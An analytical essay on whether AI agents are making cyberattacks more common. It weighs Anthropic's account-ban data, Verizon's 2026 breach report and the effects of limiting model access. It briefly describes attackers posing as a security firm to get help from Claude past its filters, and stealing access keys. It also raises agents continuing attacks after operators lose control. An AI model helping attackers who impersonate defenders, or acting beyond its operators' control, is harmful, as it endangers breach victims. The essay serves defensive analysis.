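If agents reduce the work an attack takes, attacks should eventually become more common. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. It adds up the threat posed by the attacker, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact, so malware that nobody used can still score highly.

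Most of these accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. The campaigns in which agents did most of the work were therefore unusual, at least until March 2026.

The broadest figures come from Verizon, an American telecoms company that reviews security incidents every year. Its *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. For the first time in 19 years, more breaches began this way than with stolen passwords. Verizon also says that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours.

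The headline of Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* is misleading, because the 31% of breaches it calls AI-related includes every breach that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Companies had also become slower to repair flaws, which would give attackers more opportunities even without AI. The median time to install a fix grew by 11 days in a year, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

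Verizon describes AI's main effect so far as "operational", meaning that AI automates known techniques and applies them on a larger scale. SecurityWeek reports that the typical piece of AI-assisted malware had 55 known predecessors that did the same things. These findings agree with Anthropic's but are not fully independent of them, because Anthropic supplied some of its results for Verizon's report. Verizon's data also end in 2025, before most of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report.

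None of these figures isolates the effect of agents on the number of intrusions, the losses or the speed of attacks. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare similar companies before and after attackers adopted agents, allowing for changes in how quickly those companies patched their software. They would also need to know which attacks involved an agent, and victims usually can't tell.

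### The same tools in defenders' hands

Anthropic says it sells models that can do this because defenders need the same abilities. It used Claude to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 investigation, and Mozilla has used Mythos to find flaws in Firefox. If a company repairs a flaw before releasing a product, the flaw never endangers its customers. But once the product is in use, every customer has to install the fix, and finding flaws faster doesn't make customers install it.

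Speed matters most when attackers begin to exploit flaws before defenders fix them. Installing fixes, a standard protection, can then fail without any new method of attack. As an invented example, suppose attackers need 60 days to exploit a newly published flaw and a company installs fixes after 40, so it is safe from that flaw. If agents cut the 60 days to one, the company is exposed for 39 days, and halving its repair time would still leave it exposed for 19.

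Many companies have not taken simpler precautions either. SecurityWeek reports that only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had fully corrected missing or weak extra login checks on their cloud accounts. These checks make stolen passwords much less useful to a person or an agent. At the Monterrey utility, that attempt failed because Claude couldn't guess the password. But Dragos warns that prevention will become less effective as models improve, and recommends that utilities also watch for intruders inside their industrial networks.

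Restricting access to models can hurt defenders more than attackers. GTG-1002 got help from Claude by posing as a security company, and Google Cloud reports that attackers often pose as security experts when they use Google's Gemini models. Hugging Face, which was the victim of an attack, had to rely on Chinese models because of the limits on leading American ones. A filter based on the wording of requests is likely to let some attackers through and block some defenders, because both may ask for the same thing.

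Anthropic now tries to check who is asking through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved defenders keep using Claude for work that its filters would otherwise restrict. This should help companies that apply in advance, but it is less useful to a small business that discovers an intruder before it has heard of the programme. Attackers also steal other customers' access keys, as the French-speaking hacktivist did for a month, so checking the account holder doesn't always reveal who is using the account.

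Anthropic could ban the attackers in these cases because their agents ran on its models. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, and nobody can take one back from a criminal who has downloaded it, so defenders can't count on bans to stop similar campaigns for long.

The claim that agents pose a new class of risk would be supported by evidence that they had continued an attack and chosen new victims after their operators lost control of them. It would also be supported by a lasting rise in successful attacks on organisations that fix flaws promptly and have AI tools as good as the attackers'. If successful attacks on these organisations stay rare, or fall back after an initial rise, agents will look more like earlier hacking tools, which also made attacks easier until defenders caught up.
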